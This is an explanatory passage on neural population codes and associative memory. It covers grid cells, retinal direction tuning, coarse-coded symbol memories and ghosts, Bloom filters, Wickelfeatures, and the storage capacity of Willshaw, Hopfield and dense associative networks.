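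Grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, have many more peaks. They fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, and they form modules whose cells share the same spacing, or period. In a single-peaked code, narrowing the curves reduces the number of neurons that respond to each stimulus. Shortening a grid cell's period narrows its peaks but also adds more of them, so the cell remains active over the same fraction of the space. The factor σ^D therefore disappears from the derivation, and Fisher information grows as 1/(period)² in any number of dimensions.

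The disadvantage is ambiguity. Suppose an animal is 70 centimetres along a 120-centimetre loop, and two modules have periods of 30 and 40 centimetres. The first module's activity is consistent with positions 10, 40, 70 and 100, and the second's with 30, 70 and 110. Only 70 fits both, but 40 and 30 are just 10 centimetres apart, as are 100 and 110. If noise shifts the two readings apart by more than 5 centimetres, one of these pairs becomes the better match and the estimate jumps by about 35 centimetres.

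Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, measured how long a population must accumulate spikes before such jumps become negligible. They simulated 600 neurons in up to five modules, with an ideal decoder. Shorter periods generally gave more Fisher information but required longer decoding times, and the difference was larger for two-dimensional stimuli. With two-dimensional stimuli and background firing of 2 spikes per second, only two of the tested populations eliminated the large errors within 40 milliseconds. One was entirely single-peaked, and in the other the period shrank by 5 percent from each module to the next.

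Average error can hide this problem. In one comparison, a periodic population had a lower mean squared error than a single-peaked one after about 30 milliseconds but still made occasional errors across the whole range of stimuli. Lenninger and colleagues suggest that this is why single peaks are so common in early vision, where speed is important. Their explanation is more plausible because the single-peaked code also made smaller errors in a simple spiking network without an ideal decoder, but they did not test the explanation on recordings.

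Real grid cells need not have exactly equal spacing. *Distance by de-correlation* (2025) decodes distance along a simulated 10-metre track from noisy grid cells whose spacing varies around a mean. The pattern of errors was broadly consistent with rodents' behaviour for several values of one decoding parameter, but it was sensitive to that parameter.

### Recordings from direction-selective cells

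On-Off direction-selective ganglion cells in the rabbit retina form a small population whose measured tuning widths can be compared with the optimum. These cells respond to moving edges and come in four types, with preferred directions roughly 90 degrees apart. A small moving object typically stimulates about one cell of each type. Paris, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly*, analysed recordings of 82 such cells from seven experiments in which a bar of light moved 100 times in each of 36 directions. The tuning curves were broad, with an average width of 103 degrees at half their height.

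Paris and colleagues combined the cells into 648 groups of four, one of each type, and calculated how many bits of information a group's response gives about each direction. Identifying one of 36 directions perfectly would take 5.2 bits. In 68 percent of the groups, the response gave more than 80 percent as much information about the worst-encoded direction as it did on average, so these groups did not encode directions between the four preferred ones much worse than the rest.

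They then stretched and compressed the curves in simulation. Much narrower curves would have maximized the average information, and the real widths fell short of that maximum by a median of 0.43 bits. For the worst-encoded direction, the median shortfall was only 0.18 bits. Four narrow curves would provide excellent information near the preferred directions but leave gaps between them. The σ^(D−2) rule doesn't account for these gaps because it assumes enough neurons to cover the space at any width.

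The evidence that these cells protect the worst-encoded direction is only suggestive. For about half the groups, curves narrower than the real ones would also have encoded that direction better. The match is closest, with a median shortfall of 0.06 bits, if the curves start very broad, narrow gradually and stop at the first local optimum. Tuning in young rabbits does sharpen after their eyes open, but the recordings do not show why the sharpening stops. In a second set of 23 cells, tested with a slower bar, the shortfalls were about 0.35 bits for the worst direction and 0.5 bits for the average, a smaller difference than in the first set.

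## Overlapping codes for more symbols than units

When the items are words instead of points in a space, ones that look alike, such as *cat* and *cot*, usually have different meanings, so sharing a unit seems likely to mix up those meanings. Hinton and colleagues therefore treated the mapping from spelling to meaning as a hard case for distributed representations and calculated how often such errors would occur.

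### From spelling to meaning through shared units

Their network has three layers. Units for letters in particular positions feed into word-set units, each of which responds to every word in some set. The word-set units feed into units for features of meaning. A word-set unit supports all the features that belong to any of its words, and a feature unit switches on only if every active word-set unit supports it. When the input is *cat*, the units for its features always switch on, because every active word-set unit has *cat* in its set. The unit for a false feature switches on only if each of those sets also contains some other word that has the feature.

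Suppose each word activates u word-set units, each set contains w words, and each feature belongs to a proportion p of all words. A set fails to support a feature that *cat* lacks if none of its other w − 1 words has that feature, which has probability (1−p)^(w−1). The false feature appears if none of the u sets fails to support it, so its probability is

f = [1 − (1−p)^(w−1)]^u.

The network has w/u times as many words as word-set units. With p = 0.01, u = 100 and w = 200, or two words per unit, f is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the network has 1,000 features, a false one appears about once in 2,000 words. With w = 400, or four words per unit, f rises to 0.16 and the average word gains about 160 false features. If each word activates only 21 units and each set contains 70 words, f is again about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the network has 3.3 words per unit.

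Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network in which the feature units influenced one another, so that they could correct small errors in a meaning. It learned 20 words and produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. The network showed how a shared code breaks down, though with 20 word-set units for 20 words it did not show that sharing saves units. Removing one word-set unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of eliminating one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare these substitutions to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with brain damage may read PEACH as "apricot".

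In another test, adding noise to the connections cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. Retraining the network on most of the words also improved accuracy on the words left out, because all the words depend on the same connections.

### Ghosts

The word-set network handles one word at a time. Rosenfeld and Touretzky, in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, asked how many symbols a group of binary units can hold at once. Each of the M symbols has an arbitrary set of units as its pattern. Storing a symbol turns on every unit in its pattern, so the memory holds the logical OR of the stored patterns. A symbol counts as present if all its units are on.

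A memory like this never misses a stored symbol, but the stored patterns may together include all the units of a symbol that was never stored. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call such a symbol a ghost. A ghost looks exactly like a stored symbol, so there is no general way to detect one by inspecting the memory. An observer can sometimes rule ghosts out, if every symbol that appears to be present has at least one unit that none of the others use.

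Rosenfeld and Touretzky define capacity as the largest k for which the chance of even one ghost, anywhere in the codebook, stays below a tolerance ε. They derive it for a scheme called random receptors, in which each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability s. A unit exposes an absent symbol if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and is off. After k symbols have gone into the memory, a given unit is off with probability (1−s)^k, so it exposes the absent symbol with probability s(1−s)^k. The symbol is a ghost if none of the N units exposes it. If M is much larger than k, the expected number of ghosts is therefore about M·[1 − s(1−s)^k]^N, and setting this equal to ε gives

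M = ε / [1 − s(1−s)^k]^N.

If s is too large, almost every unit is soon on. If it is too small, each symbol has few units that could expose it. The best value is s = 1/(k+1), which makes s(1−s)^k about 1/(ek) when k is large, where e is 2.718. Then

M ≈ ε·e^(N/(ek)).

For a fixed number of symbols and a fixed tolerance, capacity is proportional to the number of units. If capacity is fixed instead, the number of symbols grows exponentially with the number of units. With k = 10, adding 63 units allows ten times as many symbols, or reduces the chance of a ghost to a tenth.

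Giving every symbol a pattern of the same size works better. Rosenfeld and Touretzky found numerically that with ε = 0.01 such patterns allow about 0.0086·e^(0.468N/k) symbols. The same method is used in the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970 for checking whether an item belongs to a stored set. Each item switches on L of N bits chosen by hashing, and an absent item passes the check with probability of about (1 − e^(−kL/N))^L. The best choice of L leaves half the bits on and reduces this probability to e^(−0.48N/k), which accounts for the coefficient of 0.468 in the numerical result.

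The exponents for the two random schemes, 0.37 and 0.48, remain different however large the memory is, although Rosenfeld and Touretzky thought that the schemes become equivalent in very large memories. Ghosts come disproportionately from symbols with unusually small patterns, and assigning each unit independently always gives some symbols such patterns.

The word-set network also contains Bloom filters. A feature unit receives connections from every word-set unit in the pattern of any word with that feature, so its set of connections is the OR of those words' patterns. A false feature is a ghost in this set, which stores pM items, one for each word that has the feature. This is why the scheme needs rare features and why a modest increase in words per unit raises errors so sharply.

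The capacity formula also helps determine whether separate memories should share units. Suppose a system needs two memories, each able to hold k symbols from its own set of M. Rosenfeld and Touretzky calculate that a single memory for 2k out of 2M symbols would need about 3.8k more units than the two separate ones. They attribute the extra units to flexibility, since the merged memory can hold more than k symbols from one set when it holds fewer from the other. But their comparison allows each separate memory a ghost risk of ε, and the merged one only ε in total. If the two separate memories must also keep their combined risk to ε, the formula gives the same number of units for both designs, despite the merged memory's flexibility.

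Splitting one memory's symbols at random between two smaller memories wastes units, because one of them often ends up with more than half of the stored symbols. For 2,000 symbols and a ghost risk of 0.001, the undivided memory needs 25 to 50 percent fewer units. Splitting makes sense only if the designer knows something about which symbols will occur together.

### The working memory of DCPS

In *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, Touretzky and Hinton (1988) used a memory of this kind in DCPS, a network that applies explicit if-then rules. Its working memory holds triples of letters, such as (F A B), from an alphabet of 25. A typical rule matches (x A B) and (x C D), where x is the same letter in both, then adds (G x P) and deletes (x R x).

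DCPS has 15,625 possible triples, about six of which are present at a time. A local code would need one unit per possible triple, but DCPS uses only 2,000 units. Each unit has three random lists of six letters and responds to the 216 triples that take one letter from each list. A triple activates about 28 units on average.

To find a rule that applies, DCPS must pick individual triples out of this composite. Two more groups of 2,000 units receive input from working memory, but inhibition within each group lets only about 28 units stay on, enough for one triple. Another 333 units represent the letter x and push both groups towards triples that begin with the same letter. This is why the units respond to lists of letters instead of arbitrary sets of triples. Paul Smolensky later showed that the code is a special case of the tensor product, a general method of binding.

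Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured the memory's capacity by storing random triples until the first ghost appeared in each of 10,000 trials. The chance of a ghost reached 1 percent at 48 triples. The random-receptor formula predicts 2,000/(e × ln 1,562,500), or about 51, so they conclude that the lists of letters reduce capacity very little.

That comparison makes DCPS look better than it is. Touretzky and Hinton had adjusted the lists so that most triples have between 26 and 29 units, and patterns of nearly equal size should do better than random receptors. Unstructured random patterns of 28 units would hold about 65 triples at the same risk. The structure therefore reduces capacity by about a quarter, which may be worthwhile for the ability to match variables.

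The figure of 48 also assumes a strict test, that a triple counts as present only if all its units are on. DCPS needs a looser test, because deleting a triple switches off its units, including any it shares with stored triples. After 24 random deletions, a stored triple keeps on average only about 76 percent of its units. Touretzky and Hinton suggest treating a triple as present if 75 percent of its units are on. By that test, the memory holds about 20 random triples before an absent one passes.

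Storing a triple again restores all its units, so this erosion need not accumulate. Touretzky and Hinton's *Symbols Among the Neurons* describes an overnight run in which an early version of the system cycled through six memory states over more than a thousand rule firings without any sign of deterioration.

Similar triples are a more serious problem. The memory has a capacity of 48 random triples, but when all the stored triples have the form (F A x), the strongest absent triple passes the 75 percent test after only five are stored. After ten, all its units are on, so it appears as a ghost even under the strict test. Each unit for (F A P), for example, accepts five other letters in the third position. Once ten such letters are in the memory, a unit stays off only if it accepts none of them, which happens about 5 percent of the time. An unrelated triple such as (G S Q) can still be clearly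 identified as absent from the same memory. Touretzky and Hinton call this local blurring.

### What a guarantee costs

Rosenfeld and Touretzky also considered codes in which no set of k symbols can produce a ghost. Suppose every pattern has L units and no two patterns share more than m. Then k stored patterns cover at most km units of any other pattern, so no ghost can appear if km is less than L. Using the Johnson bound, a limit from coding theory on how many such patterns can exist, they calculated that M cannot exceed e^(0.367N/k). This is almost the same exponential as for random receptors, which suggests that ruling out ghosts might barely reduce the number of symbols a code can represent.

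Coding theorists had studied the problem since 1964, when Kautz and Singleton introduced superimposed codes, also called cover-free codes, in which the OR of any k codewords never contains another codeword. De Marco and Kowalski (2025), in *Ultra-Resilient Superimposed Codes*, summarize the results. Every such code needs a number of units of at least the order of

k²·log M / log k,

and codes exist whose length is of the order of k²·log(M/k). A guarantee therefore makes N grow roughly with the square of k, whereas a small risk of ghosts lets it grow only in proportion to k.

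The exponential limit is a correct upper bound, but codes cannot come near it when k is large. The limit is highest for patterns that occupy a fraction 1/e, or 37 percent, of the units. Two such patterns normally share about 14 percent of the units, but the guarantee allows an overlap of only 37/k percent. Typical overlaps are small enough only if L is at most about N/k. Substituting L = N/k into the Johnson bound limits M to roughly k^(N/k²), and solving for N again gives k²·log M/log k.

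Rosenfeld and Touretzky report that a search program found codes with 80 to 90 percent as many symbols as the upper bound allows, though they tested few cases. In the example they describe, with N = 200, k = 5 and m = 1, the Johnson bound allows at most 1,326 patterns, while the exponential formula gives 2.4 million. Finding codes close to the upper bound in such cases therefore does not support the exponential formula.

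There is still some doubt about exactly how many units are needed. In *Bounds on the rate of superimposed codes*, D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2014) consider log₂M/N, the number of bits per unit that a symbol's identity carries. D'yachkov and Rykov had earlier shown that this rate is at most 2·log₂k/k² for large k. The 2014 authors claim that codes with a rate of 0.542·log₂k/k² exist, which would settle the question up to a constant factor. But eleven years later, De Marco and Kowalski still give k²·log(M/k) as the best known code length.

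Kautz and Singleton also found a practical way to build such codes from Reed–Solomon codes, which turn messages into polynomials. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) describes the method. Applied to DCPS, it turns the triple (a b c) into the quadratic a + bx + cx², calculated in a finite field with 25 elements. The code has 25 groups of 25 units, one group for each x, and in each group the triple switches on the unit for its quadratic's value at that x. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, so 12 stored triples can cover at most 24 of another triple's 25 units. The code's 625 units therefore have a guaranteed capacity of 12 triples, twice what DCPS normally needs.

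The same method gives 43 groups of 43 units a guaranteed capacity of 21. That is three times as many units for less than twice the capacity, as the square law implies. DCPS could not simply adopt this code because its variable matching relies on units that respond to lists of letters.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky also include, as a point of reference, a scheme that divides the units into k slots and stores one symbol in each slot as a binary number together with its complement, the same number with 0s and 1s exchanged. The complement ensures that no symbol's code contains another's, so the scheme never produces a ghost. Each of the 15,625 triples needs 14 binary digits and therefore 28 units, so 2,000 units provide 71 slots.

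| Scheme | Number of symbols M | Capacity with N = 2,000 and M = 15,625 | Risk of a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random receptors | ε·e^(0.368N/k) | 51 | 1 percent |
| Random patterns of equal size | 0.0086·e^(0.468N/k) for ε = 0.01 | about 65 | 1 percent |
| Bounded overlap | below e^(0.367N/k) | 76 by the formula, 21 by the quadratic code | none |
| Binary slots | e^(0.347N/k) | 71 | none |

The square law does not apply to the slots because a symbol has no fixed pattern and can go into any free slot. But the network must search for an empty slot to store a symbol and check every slot to find a stored one. With overlapping patterns, each symbol always uses the same units, so a single fixed set of connections can store it or check for it. The table suggests that the advantage over slots is this convenience rather than a larger capacity.

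### Wickelfeatures

The most controversial code of this kind was in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model, a network that learned to turn English verbs such as *come* into past forms such as *came*. The model represents a word as a set of Wickelphones, each a phoneme together with its two neighbours. *Came*, for example, consists of #kA, kAm and Am#, where # marks the edge of the word. With 35 phonemes there are 45,325 possible Wickelphones, far too many for a local code.

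The model therefore uses 460 units called Wickelfeatures. Each responds to a combination of three phonetic features, one from each phoneme in a Wickelphone. For example, one unit that responds to kAm also responds to any other Wickelphone with a stop consonant such as *k* on the left, a voiced consonant or long vowel in the middle, and a nasal such as *m* on the right. It responds to some other sounds too, because of how the model groups features. Rosenfeld and Touretzky classify this as a coarse-coded symbol memory with meaningful receptive fields. The fields vary greatly in size, from 108 Wickelphones in one of their examples to 972 in another, which makes capacity hard to estimate, but capacity seemed adequate for the task. Similar-sounding verbs share units, so the model could generalize to verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland blurred the receptive fields with noise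 to strengthen this effect.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked the code in a long critique of the model, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They noted that in Oykangand, an Australian language, the words *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") consist of the same five Wickelphones, #al, alg, lga, gal and al#, so the model cannot tell them apart. They also pointed out that *slit* and *silt* have no Wickelphones in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. The model could learn to reverse the sounds of every word about as easily as it learned the past tense, although no human language has such a rule. It also gave bizarre past tenses for some new verbs, such as *membled* for *mail*.

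The two words in the Oykangand example would be identical even in a memory with a separate unit for each of the 45,325 Wickelphones, because the scheme treats a word as an unordered set of triples. The example is therefore not a ghost in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's sense. Coarse coding reduces the problem with *slit* and *silt*, since #sl and #si share some Wickelfeatures.

Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach similarly argued in a 1991 reply that many of the criticisms applied to one implementation, not to neural networks in general. Their past-tense model dropped Wickelfeatures and gave each phoneme a position in a template, but kept distributed patterns. McClelland later gave up triples in his work on reading aloud. In 1996 he, David Plaut and two colleagues blamed triples for an earlier model's poor reading of invented words, because what the network learned about a letter in one context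 did not carry over to the same letter in another.

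## Storing patterns in shared connections: the Willshaw and Hopfield networks

The working memory in DCPS holds a triple only while its units stay on. But people know far more than they have in mind at any moment, so most of what a brain stores must survive while inactive. A network can keep inactive patterns in its connection strengths, and its capacity is then measured by P, the number of patterns stored there.

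### The Willshaw network

In the 1960s, some brain researchers took the hologram as a model of memory. A hologram records the interference between two beams of light so that either beam can later recreate the other. One photographic plate can hold several such pairs. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive.

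The Willshaw associative net has a layer of input units, a layer of output units, and an on/off connection from every input to every output. All the connections are off at first. To store a pair of patterns, the network turns on the connection from each active input unit to each active output unit, and any connection that is already on stays on. At recall, each output unit counts the active inputs that reach it through connections that are on. It fires if the count equals the total number of active inputs.

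Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, gives an example with eight units in each layer and three active units in each pattern. The network stores four pairs: inputs 1, 2, 3 with outputs 4, 6, 7; inputs 2, 5, 8 with outputs 1, 5, 7; inputs 2, 4, 6 with outputs 2, 3, 6; and inputs 1, 3, 7 with outputs 3, 4, 8. In the table, 1 marks a connection that is on. The last row gives the counts when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are active.

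| Input unit | Out 1 | Out 2 | Out 3 | Out 4 | Out 5 | Out 6 | Out 7 | Out 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
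| Count for 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Outputs 4, 6 and 7 reach the threshold of three, as they should, but so does output 3. Its connection from input 2 comes from the third pair, and its connections from inputs 1 and 3 come from the fourth. The network recalls the other three pairs exactly.

This error is the kind of ghost that Rosenfeld and Touretzky described. Like the feature units in the word-set network, each output unit is a Bloom filter, here storing the set of input patterns that should make it fire.

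### Why half the connections should be on

Suppose each layer has N units and each pattern has L active units chosen at random. Storing one pair calls for L² of the N² connections to be on. After P pairs, the fraction of connections that are on is

p = 1 − (1 − L²/N²)^P ≈ 1 − e^(−PL²/N²).

An output unit outside the correct pattern fires only if all L of its connections from the active inputs are on, which has probability p^L. Willshaw's criterion allows about one such error per recall, so N·p^L = 1, or L = log₂N / log₂(1/p).

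If patterns are very sparse, specifying one output pattern takes about L·log₂N bits. Multiplying by P and dividing by the number of connections gives

bits per connection = log₂(1/p) · ln(1/(1−p)).

The information stored per connection is largest when p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 bits. Half the connections are then on, just as half the bits are on in an optimal Bloom filter, and each pattern has only log₂N active units. A conventional computer memory stores one bit per on/off element, so sharing every connection among many patterns reduces storage capacity by less than a third.

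The limit of 0.69 applies to extremely large networks. With a million units per layer and 20 active units per pattern, the network can store 1.7 billion pairs, and Willshaw estimated that it holds 0.54 bits per connection. His estimate uses an approximation for the number of possible patterns, and an exact count gives 0.58.

McClelland's *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets* gives a smaller example. With 1,000 units per layer and 10 active units per pattern, the network stores about 7,000 pairs, whereas a local code with one input unit per pair would store 1,000. The average recall includes about one false unit. According to the formulas, reducing that to one false unit in a hundred recalls means storing only about 3,800 pairs. Doubling the load to 14,000 pairs raises the average to 58 false units along with the 10 correct ones.

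McClelland also considers a network with a separate intermediate unit for each pair. It would need only 20 connections per pair, or 140,000 for 7,000 pairs, compared with a million in the Willshaw network. But someone would have to wire each intermediate unit to the right pattern, and the network could not have a unit ready for every pattern that might occur. The Willshaw network can learn any new pair with the connections it already has.

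### Damage, partial cues and limited wiring

Distributed storage tolerates damage, but only if the network stores fewer pairs. Willshaw calculated that if half of the connections that should be on have failed in the network with a million units per layer, reliable recall needs a lower threshold and 84 active units per pattern instead of 20. The network can then store only 39 million pairs, and the information stored per connection falls from 0.54 to 0.044 bits. The same figures apply to an intact network when half of the active units are missing from the cue, because a missing input has the same effect as a failed connection.

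McClelland pointed out that brains face a further difficulty because each neuron connects to perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 others, not to a whole layer. He analysed randomly connected networks and required error rates below 1 percent both for units that should be on and for units that should be off. With 1,000 connections per unit, such a network can store at most about 150 pairs, however many units it has. With 10,000, it can store about 15,000. Extra layers of relay units can overcome this limit by spreading each unit's signal more widely. McClelland estimated that if each neuron has 10,000 connections, a network storing a million pairs, with 1,000 active units in each pattern, would then fit into about 2 percent of the human cortex.

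### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a single-layer network that can recall a whole pattern from part of it. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* credits Pastur and Figotin with discovering the model in 1977 as a simplified description of a magnetic material.

The mathematics is simplest when units take the values +1 and −1. The weight between units i and j is

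wᵢⱼ = (1/N) · sum over stored patterns of xᵢxⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two units' values in a pattern. Each stored pattern therefore strengthens the connection between units that have the same value and weakens it between units that differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts in a state that resembles it. Units then update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total weighted input. Every change lowers a quantity called the energy, so the network eventually settles in a state where no unit changes.

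To see whether a stored pattern is such a state, suppose that the network is already in it. The input to a unit is a sum over all stored patterns, in which each pattern contributes the unit's value in that pattern multiplied by the pattern's overlap with the current state. The current pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself, so it contributes the correct value. Each of the other P − 1 patterns contributes an accidental overlap with variance 1/N. Multiplying the input by the unit's correct value gives

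1 + crosstalk, where the crosstalk has mean 0 and variance (P−1)/N, or about P/N.

This is the formula for reading one item out of a sum of k active patterns, with P in place of k. The inactive patterns interfere as much as if the network had added them all to its current activity.

A unit changes to the wrong value if its crosstalk is below −1. When P = 0.138N, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.37, and the probability of an error is about 0.4 percent.

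### Why recall collapses at 0.138N

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) showed in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* that recall in a very large network fails abruptly when P exceeds about 0.138N. An error rate of 0.4 percent is small and rises only gradually as P increases, but the first errors create more crosstalk, which causes further errors.

Suppose the current state has a small accidental overlap v with another stored pattern. This overlap pushes every unit slightly towards its value in that pattern. Most units have enough input to resist, but a few are close to zero and change. Their changes increase the overlap by a further amount Cv, where C depends on how many units are close to zero. The larger overlap pushes again, so the total becomes

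v(1 + C + C² + …) = v/(1 − C).

The same thing happens with all the other patterns at once, so the standard deviation of the crosstalk grows from √(P/N) to √(P/N)/(1 − C). The errors also weaken the correct signal. With a weaker signal and stronger crosstalk, more units have a net input close to zero, which increases C.

Below the critical load, this process stops after a small number of errors. At P = 0.138N it barely stops. The equations are satisfied when the signal has fallen to 0.967, C is 0.18, and the standard deviation of the crosstalk has grown from 0.37 to 0.45. About 1.6 percent of the units are then wrong, though Amit and colleagues give 1.5 percent. At slightly higher loads the equations have no solution near the stored pattern, so errors keep producing more errors until the state bears little resemblance to that pattern.

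| Load (P/N) | Units wrong after one step | Units wrong once the network settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million |
| 0.10 | 0.08 percent | 0.10 percent |
| 0.138 | 0.4 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 0.15 | 0.5 percent | Pattern lost |

Hopfield had estimated, from simulations and an argument about random noise, that recall degrades rapidly somewhere between 0.1N and 0.2N stored patterns, and the result confirmed this. The result relies on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and Amit and colleagues acknowledged that the exact threshold might be slightly higher.

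### Limits for recall without errors

Other researchers had proved that patterns are stable only if P is below N/(2 ln N), a fraction of N that approaches zero as the network grows. This limit is lower than the one Amit and colleagues found because it allows no wrong units, while theirs allows a small fraction.

The stricter limits follow from the same crosstalk formula. The probability that a given unit is wrong is roughly e^(−N/(2P)), ignoring factors that matter less in large networks. For a pattern to have no wrong units, N times this probability must be small, so P must be below N/(2 ln N). For every pattern to be perfect, the expected number of errors among all N·P units must be small. Since P is nearly proportional to N, N·P grows almost as N², which doubles the logarithm and halves the limit to N/(4 ln N). McEliece and colleagues (1987) proved both limits in *The capacity of the Hopfield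 associative memory*.

| Criterion | Largest P | With N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network settles close to the pattern | 0.138N | 138,000 |
| Most patterns recalled perfectly | N/(2 ln N) | about 36,000 |
| All patterns recalled perfectly | N/(4 ln N) | about 18,000 |

A memory should also correct errors in the cue. If a fraction ρ of the units start with the wrong value, the signal on the first step falls from 1 to 1 − 2ρ, while the crosstalk stays the same size. Requiring the network to recover the pattern in one step therefore multiplies its capacity by (1 − 2ρ)², which is 0.64 when 10 percent of the units are wrong. Allowing several steps makes recovery easier.

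These calculations assume that the errors in the cue are random. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that when P is below N/(4 ln N), the network can correct any errors in a fixed small fraction of the units, even if an adversary chooses which units to change.

### States that no one stored

The network can also settle in spurious states, which match no stored pattern. The simplest is a mixture of three patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. This mixture agrees with each pattern at three quarters of the units, so its overlap with each is ½. A unit's input from the three patterns is half the sum of its values in them, which always has the same sign as the majority. The mixture is therefore stable if crosstalk from the remaining patterns is small enough.

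Amit and colleagues found that these mixtures are stable only when P is below about 0.03N. A network of 1,000 units with 20 stored patterns has 9,120 such mixtures, because the sign-reversed copy of each pattern is also stable and can be part of a mixture. Storing more patterns eliminates the mixtures, since the added crosstalk makes them unstable before it destroys the stored patterns.

Randomness in the updates has a similar effect. With few stored patterns, mixtures disappear once a unit whose input is 1 has a little over a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value, but the stored patterns survive much more noise. In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, Betteti, Baggio and colleagues (2025) instead let the cue change the connections during recall, as well as set the starting state. This helps the network choose one pattern when the cue is a mixture.

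Other spurious states, which physicists call spin-glass states, have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. They exist at every load, and when the network stores more than about 0.051N patterns, they have lower energy than the stored patterns. Recall still works up to 0.138N patterns because the network settles near a stored pattern before it can reach them.

### Correlated and sparse patterns

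The 0.138 limit assumes that patterns are random and that +1 and −1 are equally common. Suppose each unit is independently +1 in 60 percent of the patterns. Two patterns then overlap by 0.04 on average, and each stored pattern pushes every unit towards +1 by an average of 0.008. These pushes add up instead of cancelling. With 125 patterns they total 1, which is enough to cancel the signal at every unit that should be −1. Adding units does not help, because neither average depends on N.

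The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's average activity before calculating the weights, so that only departures from the average affect them. This removes the shared bias but not other similarities between patterns. Some structured sets of patterns are easier to store than random ones. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* describes a learning rule that stores exponentially many patterns in a network with pairwise connections, when each pattern represents a group of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. For random patterns with equal numbers of +1s and −1s, no learning rule can store more than 2N patterns.

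Subtracting the average also makes it possible to use sparse patterns. Suppose units are 0 or 1, a fraction f of them are active in each pattern, and the weights are

wᵢⱼ = sum over stored patterns of (xᵢ − f)(xⱼ − f) / (N·f·(1−f)).

During recall, the inputs to units that should be on and off then differ by 1 on average. Only the fN active units send signals, so the variance of the crosstalk is P·f/N instead of P/N. The number of falsely active units must also stay well below fN, or they would outnumber the correct ones. For small f, this requires P to be below about

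N / (2f·ln(1/f)).

Tsodyks and Feigel'man (1988) showed in *The Enhanced Storage Capacity in Neural Networks with Low Activity Level* that capacity grows in proportion to N/(f·ln(1/f)) as the fraction of active units, f, falls.

The formula overestimates the increase at realistic levels of sparsity, but the increase is still large. With 100,000 units, 1 percent of them active in each pattern, a threshold of 0.6 and 300,000 stored patterns, one step of recall misses about 12 of the 1,000 correct units and adds about 21 false ones. Hopfield's original network would fail with more than about 14,000 patterns.

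As f falls, the number of patterns can grow without limit, but the information stored grows only about sixfold, because a sparse pattern carries only about N·f·log₂(1/f) bits. Multiplying this by the maximum P gives a limit of 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per connection, compared with about 0.12 bits for Hopfield's network at 0.138N patterns, after allowing for errors. The Willshaw network comes close to 0.72 bits with connections that are only on or off. These gains support Rolls and Treves's claim that sparse patterns raise capacity in some networks but not all. Hopfield's original rule would work very badly with sparse patterns, because nearly every unit would have the same value in nearly every pattern.

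### Dense associative memories and attention

The energy of Hopfield's network is, apart from a constant, −N/2 times the sum of the squares of the current state's overlaps with all the stored patterns. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) replaced the square with a higher power n, which shrinks the small accidental overlaps relative to the large overlap of the correct pattern. A pattern's contribution to a unit's input is then proportional to its overlap raised to the power n − 1, so the variance of the crosstalk is proportional to P/N^(n−1). The number of patterns, P, can therefore grow almost as fast as N^(n−1). For perfect recall with 1,000 units, their formula gives about 24,000 patterns when n = 3, compared with 72 when n = 2.

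Demircigil and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, used an exponential function instead of a power and proved that the network can store nearly 2^(N/2) random patterns. This figure cannot be improved much, because two patterns in a random set of about that size are likely to be identical.

These capacities are less impressive when measured per connection rather than per unit. With n = 3, each connection joins three units instead of two, and the network has about N³/6 connections. Roughly N² patterns of N bits contain N³ bits, so the information per connection does not grow with N. Krotov and Hopfield later showed that pairwise connections can produce the same behaviour if the network has an extra layer with one unit for each stored pattern. That layer is a local code in which each pattern has its own N connections, so patterns no longer share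 connections, and exponential capacity requires exponentially many units. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory also uses a large extra layer but lets patterns share it. Chou (1987) showed in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential* that this memory's capacity can grow exponentially with the length of its addresses.

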